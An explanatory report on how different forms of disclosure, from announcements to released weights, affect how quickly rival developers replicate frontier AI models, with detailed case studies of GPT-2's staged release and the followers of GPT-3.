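# How the form of disclosure affects how quickly others replicate frontier AI capabilities

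## What each form of disclosure gives away, and how replication is timed

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when one company shows a new capability, others usually reach it later. The length of the delay matters commercially to the first company. It also matters to governments and safety researchers, who have roughly that long to prepare before more developers have the capability. The first company can decide how much to disclose, but not how hard its rivals work or how many chips they own.

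A model begins as a design, called its architecture, and a large body of data. In training, computers run through the data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Compute is the processing that developers use to train, test or run a model, and they measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in money. Anyone who has the trained weights can run and modify the model without repeating that training, whereas someone who has only a description of the method has to pay for a training run. In this report, the leader is the developer that first shows a capability, and a follower is a developer that reaches it later.

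### From an announcement to the finished model

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges releases on a scale of six levels, from fully closed through staged, hosted, API and downloadable release to fully open. The scale ranks releases mainly by what outsiders can do with the model. Replication, meaning the training of a new model with the same design and about the same performance, depends at least as much on what outsiders know about how the leader built the original. Solaiman lists the "components for replication" separately, which are a technical paper on the training process, the training code, the configuration settings and the measurements logged during training. Developers can disclose a lot about their method while restricting access to the model, or the reverse. OpenAI, for example, released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 with a full method paper and hosted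 access but no weights, while many other developers have released weights without the data or training code.

| Form of disclosure | What a follower gets | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Knowledge that the goal is reachable, perhaps with chosen examples | Nearly everything else |
| Restricted access | Use of the model, if the developer selects the follower | Method and weights |
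| Hosted access | Outputs for inputs of the follower's own choosing | Method and weights |
| Report | Test scores and an outline of the data and training | Enough of the method to repeat it |
| Method paper | Design, training procedure and settings | Working code, data and weights |
| Code and data | The means to repeat the training | The finished model |
| Weights | The finished model, to run and modify | Data and training code, unless the developer adds them |

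An announcement can mislead as well as inform, because developers pick the examples. Solaiman mentions image generators whose makers showed only animals or human silhouettes, which gives outsiders little idea of the system's range. Even so, a follower learns that someone has solved the problem, and that alone may justify funding an attempt to replicate it.

With hosted access, users reach the model on the developer's own servers through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests in bulk. They see only inputs and outputs. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that the hidden procedure in between may combine several models with processing before and after them, so a user cannot assume that an answer came from one model alone. Outsiders can still infer some details. Researchers used a testing tool from EleutherAI,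 an independent research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 versions behind OpenAI's API. Restricted access limits use to organisations that the developer selects and can later cut off, although Solaiman warns that users share screens and logins.

A release paper and its model card (a standard summary sheet) typically give too little detail for anyone to replicate the model, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). A method paper adds the architecture, the training process and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as batch size that developers fix before training. Finding good settings takes trial runs, so a follower who can read them saves compute. *Publication decisions for large language models*, part of a 2022 study of how GPT-3's capabilities spread, puts the saving at 8% of the compute cost of replicating a model like GPT-3, with a 90% interval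 from 1% to 20%.

The value of training code depends on who receives it. Training code includes the programs that filter the data, the training scripts with all their settings, and the code for testing. The same study estimates that early publication of GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI, whose contributors mostly worked part-time, about two months, and Meta about two weeks. Leading developers already have equivalent private code, so the author expects late publication to save them a month at most. These are one researcher's best guesses, with wide intervals, but it is plausible that followers gain more when they have built less themselves.

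When a developer releases a model's weights, followers need to wait only as long as the download takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that the developer cannot take the release back, because anyone may have kept or re-hosted a copy. Large models still need expensive hardware to run, and having a model is not the same as knowing how to train the next one. *Publication decisions for large language models* concludes that open weights speed up work on adapting a model to particular tasks, but that they probably did little for the development of more advanced models. That conclusion is based on weights released about two years after GPT-3, when the leaders had moved on, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if a leader released its best model's weights at once.

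People often call any downloadable model "open source", which blurs a distinction that matters for replication. The G7 countries' digital and technology ministers have proposed four labels:

- "weights available", for weights under a licence that restricts their use;
- "open weights", for weights under an unrestricted licence;
- "open source", which adds the training code and at least a detailed account of the data;
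- "open source with open data", which adds all of the data.

From here on, "open-weight model" is used in the broader sense of any model whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer provides. Models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of open-model downloads in 2022 to just below 40% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Some developers still disclose their data. The Swiss developers of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, released weights and training code under a permissive licence and identified every dataset they used, all of them public.

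A developer can also use several forms of disclosure over time. In a staged release, it publishes a system in steps, with the most capable version last, so any statement about how open a model was should include a date.

### What a follower still has to supply

A follower without the weights needs compute, skilled people, data and ideas. The fullest attempt to compare these inputs is the 2022 study mentioned above, Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. In it, Ben Cottier examined nine models similar to GPT-3 and found that compute held followers back most, followed by expertise. Data cost far less, and most of the ideas were already public. For an average project, total compute (including failed runs and preliminary experiments) cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81. Salaries understate how hard it is to get skilled people,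 because a team that has never trained a large model cannot simply hire that experience at the going rate.

Money and skill can partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimated that with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million, a developer could afford more mistakes, and roughly four people with two years' relevant experience between them would be enough. These are 2022 estimates for a 2020 model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so fewer developers trying to replicate one can afford mistakes today.

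The same disclosure can therefore be decisive for one follower and nearly worthless to another. A university group that reads a complete description of a method still lacks the chips to replicate the result. A large company may have ample chips, data and engineers and lack only confidence that a particular approach will work.

Developers who know how a new method works still have to run experiments and train a model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, observes that a follower who understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to complete a training run, which might take three months. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI can learn from their rivals' work, but they use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Any route that involves training a model therefore has a minimum delay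 that disclosure cannot shorten.

### Routes by which a capability spreads

Cottier distinguished four routes by which a second developer comes to hold what the first one has.

- **Open publication.** The original developer, or someone with its permission, makes the model, code or data public.
- **Replication.** A follower trains a model from a random starting point with an identical architecture, and its performance differs from the original's by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks (standard tests). Cottier admits that the 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary.
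- **Incremental research.** A follower makes a relatively small change to an existing method and obtains a comparable or better result.
- **Multiple discovery.** Two developers arrive at the same idea or result independently.

Strict replication is rarer than the word's popularity suggests. A company that can afford a training run would generally rather improve on the leader's design than copy it, and until May 2022 incremental research was the main way other developers obtained models of GPT-3's class. Multiple discovery differs from the other routes because the second developer would have succeeded even if the first had disclosed nothing, and this difference matters for timing.

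Followers can still learn from a developer that publishes nothing about its method. In distillation, a follower trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires some access to that model but no knowledge of how it works. Hosted access therefore gives away more than the table above suggests. Epoch AI says methods also spread through gossip between researchers and through people moving between companies. It notes that these moves go in both directions, so leaders also learn from followers.

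Theft and leaks can hand over the weights themselves. Cottier left theft, leaks and espionage out of the study because they did not seem to have mattered in those cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025, but casts doubt on whether AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Stability AI first offered the image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and leaked weights were circulating 12 days later, before the planned release.

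### One event, several lags

A lag is the time between the first system reaching a given level of capability and a follower's system reaching it. This definition leaves three choices open.

Timing replication involves three choices. The first is whose system counts. A rival company may match the leader long before the first open-weight model does, and the open-weight date matters more to anyone worried about wide access or hoping for it. The second is which date to use for each system, since companies finish training a model, announce it and release it at different times. The third is how close the match must be. Exact copies are easy to recognise but rare. Most people care about comparable systems, which reach the same capability by the same method or another, but whether two systems are comparable depends on the tests.

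The replication lag for GPT-3 depends on how it is measured. DeepMind had developed a better model, Gopher, 7 months after GPT-3's publication in May 2020, but didn't tell the public about it until 19 months after. Meta's deliberate replication took 23 months and was the first model of about equal quality whose weights outsiders could obtain, on request. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 about four months sooner than it did, and counting from that earlier date would add about four months to each lag. All of these measures are valid, but comparing two cases is meaningful only if both use the same dates and the same kind of follower.

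### How long it took, and how much sooner it came

Even a carefully defined lag does not measure the effect of disclosure. If the leader succeeds on date *L* and the follower on date *F*, the lag is *F* − *L*. The effect of the disclosure is the time it saved, *F\** − *F*, where *F\** is the date on which the follower would have succeeded without it. For example, two followers could each match a leader after six months, but the disclosure would have saved no time for one that was already on the same path and would have finished on the same day anyway, and a year for one that would otherwise have needed eighteen months.

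Only *F\** − *F* bears on whether a developer should publish, and nobody observes *F\**. Estimates of it rest on judgement, and honest estimates have wide ranges. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have taken six months to find either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them (the regular relation between a model's size, data and compute and its performance), with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months. The effect of publishing also depends on what it is compared with. Publishing a method might save followers a lot of time compared with total secrecy but very little compared with a bare announcement, if most of the benefit comes from learning that the capability is achievable.

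Epoch AI calls that last possibility a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough makes the others realise that they can do it too and pour effort into it. The name refers to Roger Bannister, who in 1954 became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes. According to the popular story, his run removed a mental barrier for many other runners. Science of Running's *The Roger Bannister Effect* (2017) checked this story against the records. Only one more runner broke four minutes that season, and ten had done so within two and a half years. Records at other distances also stalled and then fell, without any such barrier being broken. The 5,000-metre record stood for twelve years and then dropped by twenty seconds between 1954 and 1956. The 1,500-metre record had stuck at 3:43.0, which corresponds to a mile of just over four minutes. More likely, the Second World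 War had interrupted athletics, and competition and better training then brought all the times down together.

AI has such common causes too. Chips improve and public methods accumulate, so several developers may succeed within months of one another whether or not the first announces anything. But the effect is more plausible in AI than in running. Bannister's rivals would have trained and raced anyway, while an AI developer has to commit millions of dollars to one approach before knowing whether it works, and a rival's success bears directly on that decision. Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and compute for a model like GPT-3, and mainly lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that making them larger improved them so predictably. He thought the other published details made little difference to them. The dates alone cannot confirm his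 view, because OpenAI published the results and the method in the same paper.

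## GPT-2: a public method with the largest model held back

OpenAI's release of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, comes closer to separating the method from the finished model. In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper describing how it built GPT-2, but it withheld the weights of the largest version for another nine months. During that time several other teams built similar models, and some of them also withheld the weights.

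GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It had more than ten times as many parameters (individual weights) as OpenAI's previous model, but much the same design. Given a few lines of text, it could continue coherently for a page or more, although a good passage often took several tries. OpenAI trained four sizes and released them in order during 2019:

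- 14 February: 124 million parameters (OpenAI first gave the figure as 117 million), with the paper and code for generating text
- May: 355 million, with a collection of outputs from all four sizes
- 20 August: 774 million
- 5 November: 1.5 billion, 264 days after the announcement

In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was also withholding the training code and the dataset. It worried that people would use the full model to automate misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks.

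A senior member of OpenAI told Toby Shevlane that the decision to hold back the largest model was also partly symbolic, because publication habits had to start changing years before models became really dangerous. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how they share their work. OpenAI had no full release schedule at the start. In February it promised to revisit the strategy in six months, and in May it adopted the term "staged release".

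The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some called the model nothing special and suspected a bid for media attention. One critic joked that GPT-2 must be dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a test of predicting Wikipedia text by 0.8 points of perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word (lower is better). That test was a selective choice, since GPT-2 cut the record perplexity from 99 to 8.6 on LAMBADA, a test that requires a model to keep track of a whole passage.

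The online magazine The Gradient published both sides of the argument. The essay *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accepted that people might misuse GPT-2 but argued that suppressing access is appropriate only for certain dangerous technologies, and that GPT-2 wasn't one of them. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

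### Five comparable systems

Shevlane's thesis and the developers' own posts give the following picture of the main systems that other teams built before November 2019.

| System and team | Date (2019) | Largest size | Compute | Weights of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover: University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Late May | Similar to the full GPT-2 | Google Cloud credits | To researchers on request; public in September |
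| Connor Leahy, undergraduate in Munich | Early June | 1.5 billion | About $43,000, free from Google | Withheld |
| Megatron-LM: NVIDIA | August | 8.3 billion | Many GPUs in parallel | Withheld, but code public |
| OpenGPT-2: two master's students at Brown University | 22 August | 1.5 billion | About $50,000 for one run, free from Google | Public |
| CTRL: Salesforce | September | 1.6 billion | Google's AI chips | Public |

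The Grover team built a model similar in design to GPT-2 but trained it on news articles, along with details such as each article's headline and web address. A user could then supply a headline and get a matching article. In tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that Grover needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce a realistic article. The team published its training code, which OpenAI had not done.

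Leahy worked from the paper and the code that came with the small model, which he told Shevlane was "basically 80%" of what he needed. He had never used this type of model before. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. He had to guess what the paper left out, including how OpenAI adjusted the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) and joined texts together in the training data. He also collected his own data and used a different training algorithm, because the original needed more memory than he had.

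Leahy's model was much worse than GPT-2. In *Addendum*, he reported a perplexity of 109.47 on LAMBADA, against 8.63 for the original, and 43.79 on a set of Wikipedia articles, against 18.67. He doubted that his model wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest one, although he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He thought the faults would be easy to fix, and Zellers agreed that another month and more data might have been enough. Still, a model with the right design and size can perform far worse than the original when small details of its training are wrong.

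Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the students behind OpenGPT-2, had a better starting point. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, explains that they adapted Grover's code and barely changed its settings. They took the training objective, the program that splits text into units, and the method of collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted from OpenAI. They had no details of how OpenAI had filtered those pages, and OpenAI did not answer their questions. On most datasets, their model scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 but better than the second largest, making it the closest documented match to the largest model.

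The other two systems are harder to compare with GPT-2. NVIDIA scaled up the GPT-2 design more than fivefold, mainly to solve the problem of splitting such a large training run across many machines. Salesforce trained CTRL to follow labels, so that a user could ask for text in a particular style, such as that of a conspiracy forum. Both models were larger than GPT-2, but Leahy's model shows that size doesn't guarantee performance.

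### How much delay the withholding caused

The argument that OpenAI gained little by withholding the model rests on how easily others could build one like it. Most of the necessary techniques were public before GPT-2. A Google post that OpenAI staff had read in January 2019 listed generating realistic, long articles among the possible uses of a related design, so Google might well have built a similar model without OpenAI's paper. In February, a New York University professor predicted that one person with enough compute could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. The work took the Grover team about that long, from April to late May. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, which did not specify at what size.

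Compute was cheap for a company but not for a student. Gokaslan and Cohen's $50,000 figure covers a single training run. Their whole project used about $500,000 of free compute to train ten models, of which the first was the best. Gokaslan thought that someone patient and frugal could have trained one for under $10,000. Google and NVIDIA both helped people copy GPT-2 while OpenAI was trying to hold it back. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google had a commercial reason to provide free compute, because papers on GPT-2-like models advertised its AI chips, which were then much easier to use for such models than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA plausibly published the Megatron-LM code in response.

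Even so, the public could not download comparable weights until OpenGPT-2 appeared, 189 days after the announcement. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that a malicious actor could have downloaded a model like the full GPT-2 only after 4 to 7 months. The low end seems reasonable because, from late May, the Grover team gave its largest model to applicants after little more than a web search for their names.

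Withholding the largest model for the last eleven weeks probably achieved very little. OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter model two days before OpenGPT-2 came out, and readers in a Cornell University survey found the 774-million model's text almost as credible as the largest model's. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the credibility scores as 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. By this measure, most of the capability was public by late August, whether one counts OpenAI's own release or OpenGPT-2.

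Withholding GPT-2 also led some people to replicate it. The Grover team and the Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2, and built their own models after failing to get adequate access. OpenAI had offered the Grover team a demonstration of one of the smaller withheld models, but without the weights or any control over how it sampled text. The secrecy attracted Leahy, who told Shevlane that it was "much cooler to do something scary". The dates therefore show how fast motivated outsiders could replicate GPT-2, but fewer would have tried if OpenAI had released it.

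An average delay also doesn't show how much the wait differed between groups. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by assuming that each group finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. The chance that the group still has no substitute at time *t* is *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. If the model is worth *q* to the group, immediate release raises the group's expected capability at time *t* by *q* × *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. After six months, this gain is 14% of *q* for a group with an average wait of three months and 78% for one with an average wait of two years.

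In GPT-2's case, a government or a large company could have trained its own model within months, but small-time spammers and most academics who wanted to work on defences could not. Commey stresses that a longer delay for defenders does not by itself make release the better policy, because release also helps spammers.

### What OpenAI did with the time

The argument for the delay is that even a few months were useful, because OpenAI learned about potential misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that staff monitored forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. They found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing the software to do it. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI concluded that low-skilled users were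 a less immediate threat than it had thought, but admitted that it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

Four outside research groups studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, but a detector in real use would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

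OpenAI released the full model anyway. It said that the model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous size's and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also said it was continuing its original plan, although others had released larger models. But the senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. It is therefore hard to tell how much difference the research made. No finding led OpenAI to stop or reverse the release, and the absence of misuse could mean either that the precautions worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

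OpenAI also had only four partners. In April, a colleague on the policy team had alarmed the same senior member by pointing out how far OpenAI was from having enough research to make good decisions. One of the more useful defensive results came from a replication, Grover, whose largest model could identify text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. The Grover team argued that researchers needed access to strong generators to build good detectors. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says that outside auditors in partnerships may also fear losing their early access if they publish unflattering results, and recommends that a neutral board choose who gets access.

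### Why other developers held back

Several other teams could have ended the delay earlier but did not, which is the best evidence that OpenAI's decision affected more than its own model. Hugging Face, then a chatbot company with a strong commitment to open research, trained its own version and said it would release nothing larger than OpenAI had. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same, although it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk of fake news. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard withheld a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

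Their reasons were mostly about fairness and reputation, and had little to do with a belief that GPT-2 was dangerous. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to overtake OpenAI after borrowing so much from it. According to the senior member of OpenAI, NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity. Zellers considered his detectors an adequate defence, but held back Grover's largest model at first so as not to "rub people the wrong way".

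Leahy had announced that he would release his model on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to, but he publicly changed his mind. He was still inclined to release it after an hour's conversation with OpenAI staff about disinformation. Then Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that GPT-2 itself hardly mattered, but that developers of dangerous systems would one day need to be able to take their time without ridicule. Leahy agreed and withheld the weights. Commenters on *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online discussion of the decision, pointed out that this was a symbolic gesture, since his model was weaker than the one anyone could already download.

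Shevlane thinks restraint was easier for companies than for universities, because companies review papers before publication and employ lawyers and policy staff. Salesforce was an exception, releasing CTRL after its researchers consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. The researchers argued that release would help others reproduce the work and build defences, and that voluntary restraint by scientists was not an adequate way to govern misuse.

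Voluntary restraint lasts only until one capable team declines to join in, so it depends heavily on how many teams are capable. For GPT-2, those teams included students with a sponsor. Fewer teams could replicate GPT-3, which took far more compute to train, but the number grows as costs fall. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that anyone could by then train a model equivalent to the smallest GPT-2 in an hour and a half on rented hardware.

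## GPT-3: a full method paper and hosted access, but no weights

OpenAI used roughly a hundred times as much compute to train GPT-3 as it had for GPT-2, which put replication out of reach for students with a sponsor. It published the method on 28 May 2020 and soon let outsiders use the model through an API. It kept the weights and training code private and, unlike with GPT-2, didn't release any smaller versions.

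GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. Like GPT-2, it predicts the next word, but users can get it to do a new task, such as translation or simple arithmetic, by putting a few examples in the prompt instead of training it further.

### How Cottier studied the followers

The best evidence on how other developers caught up is still Cottier's 2022 study. He defined a "GPT-3-like model" as a text-predicting model that uses all of its parameters for every word, takes at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train (about a third of GPT-3's compute) and has roughly enough data for its size. Cottier used compute as a proxy for capability because developers report results on different tests and nobody can fairly compare a Chinese model with an English one on the same questions. Compute is an imperfect proxy because a developer can waste it.

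He searched a public database of AI systems, asked experts what he had missed, and found 13 models that met the definition by September 2022. He then studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Two of them, PanGu-alpha (from a Chinese collaboration that included Huawei) and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, fell below the threshold, but he included them because they looked like unsuccessful attempts to build something in GPT-3's class.

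The project took about 500 hours and drew on interviews or emails with about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had worked on large language models. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many of the estimates have ranges spanning a factor of ten, that all the cases come from one narrow field, and that many conclusions rest on argument and intuition. Cottier got information directly from the developers of only three of the nine models. He also warns in the notes to his database that it is incomplete and that he did not always use the most reliable sources available. The publication dates are reliable, but the costs are rough, and the estimates of what would have happened without disclosure are informed guesses. The bracketed ranges below are his 90% intervals.

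### Who matched GPT-3, and when

| Model and developer | Training finished | Made public | Compared with GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better | Nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo: AI21 Labs | About June 2021 | August 2021 | Roughly similar | Nobody outside (API only) |
| PaLM: Google | About late 2021 | April 2022 | Much better | Nobody outside |
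| GPT-NeoX-20B: EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | Worse | Anyone |
| OPT-175B: Meta | About January 2022 | May 2022 | Equal at first count, later judged worse | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM: BigScience | Mid-2022 | Mid-2022 | Worse | Anyone |
| GLM-130B: Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | Mid-2022 | August 2022 | Probably better | Applicants, after approval |

The South Korean internet company Naver announced the first comparable model in May 2021, a year after GPT-3. Inspur, Baidu, and Microsoft working with NVIDIA followed by the end of that year. None of these companies made its model's weights widely available. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a collaboration that included one. By contrast, two master's students had produced the closest match to GPT-2.

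The developers who offered weights were mostly reacting to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's. Meta complained in its OPT-175B paper that restricted access kept researchers from studying how such models work. BigScience, an open collaboration started by Hugging Face, gave a similar reason for training BLOOM. Lack of access had also partly motivated GPT-2's replicators, but replicating GPT-3 took far more money. French research agencies gave BigScience about €3 million worth of compute.

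The figure of 23 months for Meta's replication needs correcting. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which just met Cottier's threshold for a replication. Readers then told him that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse in practice. In January 2023 he added a note accepting that both OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely well below GPT-3 overall. He told one reader that if he were starting again, he probably wouldn't count OPT-175B as a successful replication.

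Without OPT-175B, the study has no successful strict replication of GPT-3. The first comparable model whose weights outsiders could get would be GLM-130B, 26 months after GPT-3's publication, but whether it is comparable is uncertain. Its developers reported better scores than GPT-3's on three tests, but they had some incentive to select favorable ones, and Cottier spent only about two hours on the model.

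### Three lags for one model

Cottier counts 7 months from OpenAI's publication of GPT-3 to the completion of Gopher, and 19 months to Gopher's public announcement. His best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, so Gopher was finished about 14 months after GPT-3.

The 14-month figure measures how far DeepMind was behind OpenAI. The 7-month figure measures how long DeepMind took to catch up after the GPT-3 paper came out, so it is the most relevant to disclosure, although DeepMind had started scaling up its language models before then. Anyone relying on announcements would have put the lag at 19 months and believed, for a year after DeepMind caught up, that it had nothing comparable.

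OpenAI and DeepMind could both have published sooner. After allowing three months for testing the model and writing the paper, Cottier put the delay to GPT-3 at four months. By similar reasoning, DeepMind held Gopher back for about nine months. A senior member of OpenAI told Toby Shevlane in an interview that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about advanced AI, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". The wait was tense because a rival could have published first and taken the credit.

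Cottier thinks the delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher both significantly slowed other developers, although he didn't estimate by how much. The case is stronger for GPT-3. If rivals were waiting for evidence that much larger models were worth the money, they couldn't get it until OpenAI published. By the time DeepMind finished Gopher, rivals already had that evidence but still lacked DeepMind's more detailed findings on training large models.

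### Why the later model cost a seventh as much

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

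These are Rethink Priorities' estimates, except for the project times, which come from a more detailed part of Cottier's study. The estimates of total compute are the least certain because they depend on the assumption that a project uses two to five times as much compute as its final run. That range is based on Cottier's intuition and one expert's opinion.

Most of the fall in cost came from better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA's V100, which can do at most 125 trillion operations a second, while Meta used the newer A100, which can do 312 trillion and has more than twice the memory. Renting either cost about the same on Google's cloud in 2022. More memory per chip lets a developer split the model across fewer chips. Cottier thought the A100 could be up to six times as efficient overall. Meta also seems to have used more of its chips' capacity, reaching 47% of their theoretical speed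 against 21% for OpenAI, though developers may not measure this the same way.

A follower starting after March 2022 could have saved even more by using a method that DeepMind published that month. DeepMind had found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. It fitted a formula for a model's prediction error, or loss, *L*, in terms of the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in training, *D*:

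*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the loss formula gives about 2.00. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, and Cottier looked for the combination of parameters and tokens that would reach the same loss with the least compute. He found one with about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, which needs 1.05 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. The saving is approximate because equal loss does not guarantee equal performance on particular tasks. It is still far larger than his estimate of what followers saved by reading OpenAI's own settings, and it came from a rival's paper nearly two years later.

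### What each disclosure saved

The table sets Cottier's estimates for hyperparameters and training code beside those for data and for the results themselves.

| Item | Did OpenAI disclose it? | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Yes | Saved 8% (1–20%) of the compute for a replication |
| Training code | No | Cost EleutherAI two months (one to six) and Meta two weeks (one to six) |
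| Training data and the code to prepare it | No | Cost EleutherAI four weeks (one to ten) |
| The results themselves | Yes | Saved DeepMind and Google six months (1–18) |

The 8% is an example of how Cottier made these estimates. He first guessed that finding good hyperparameters takes 35% of a project's compute, while a researcher at an AI company suggested about 10%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, and then halved it to 8% because followers could have started from settings published for other models. For a project on the scale of OPT-175B, this would save about $440,000.

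EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings because it couldn't afford to search for its own at that size. Rethink Priorities estimates that this saved one month, though a more detailed part of the study gives two weeks. The discrepancy matters little given the ranges of the estimates, but it shows how rough they are.

GPT-3's training code would have helped EleutherAI more than Meta because EleutherAI had more code left to write. Its volunteers began their code in December 2020 and worked on it for more than a year, whereas Meta had experienced engineers who could write most of what they needed.

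The difference is smaller as a share of each project's length. Two months is about 14% of EleutherAI's 14 months, and two weeks is about 18% of Meta's 11 weeks. On these figures, EleutherAI would have gained more time mainly because its whole project took longer. Published code can also help any follower only so much, because each developer has to adapt its training program to its own hardware.

The estimate for data rests on similar reasoning. EleutherAI built its own dataset, the Pile, without funding. Removing duplicate documents alone took several days, and Cottier guessed that the whole job took at least ten times as long. He estimated that collecting GPT-3's raw text cost about $660,000 and that total compute cost about 31 times as much (range 7–97).

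### Compute was the main barrier

Cottier considered the cost of compute the main obstacle to matching GPT-3, and every developer that did so had roughly $1–10 million to spend on it. Expertise was the second obstacle, because splitting a model across hundreds of chips is difficult engineering. About 40% (15–60%) of the people on a typical team worked on such problems. Only teams of ten or more succeeded, with the possible exception of BLOOM, which had a small core group and many outside contributors.

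EleutherAI, which was founded to replicate GPT-3, is his main example of a follower that had the method but lacked the compute. It started on chips that Google lent it for free, but needed more. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, then provided NVIDIA chips for free because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what people training large models would need. EleutherAI finished a 20-billion-parameter model, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, and spent essentially none of its own money on compute.

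Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, first told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. He later estimated a 40–50% chance that the group had the necessary skills. Cottier suspected that even this estimate was too high, since a team usually discovers new problems when it trains a larger model.

EleutherAI may have stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice. If so, the size of GPT-NeoX-20B reflects what the group thought worth training as well as what it could manage, and is weaker evidence of a compute barrier. Compute was still a barrier, though. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, told Cottier that the group was "quite compute-constrained" and could not do as much testing as it should have.

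Gifts of compute let some followers get past the barrier, and Cottier ranked them second among the factors that sped up replication. EleutherAI, BigScience and Tsinghua University all benefited, with Zhipu AI paying to train Tsinghua's GLM-130B. These gifts helped smaller groups approach the leaders' 2020 results, but by then the leaders had built better models.

### Tools and data from other developers

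The release of free tools for training large models came third in that ranking. OpenAI hadn't explained or released the software it used to train GPT-3, but other developers gradually released their own. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade", in which people publish tools, data and smaller models that make it easier to replicate a closed model.

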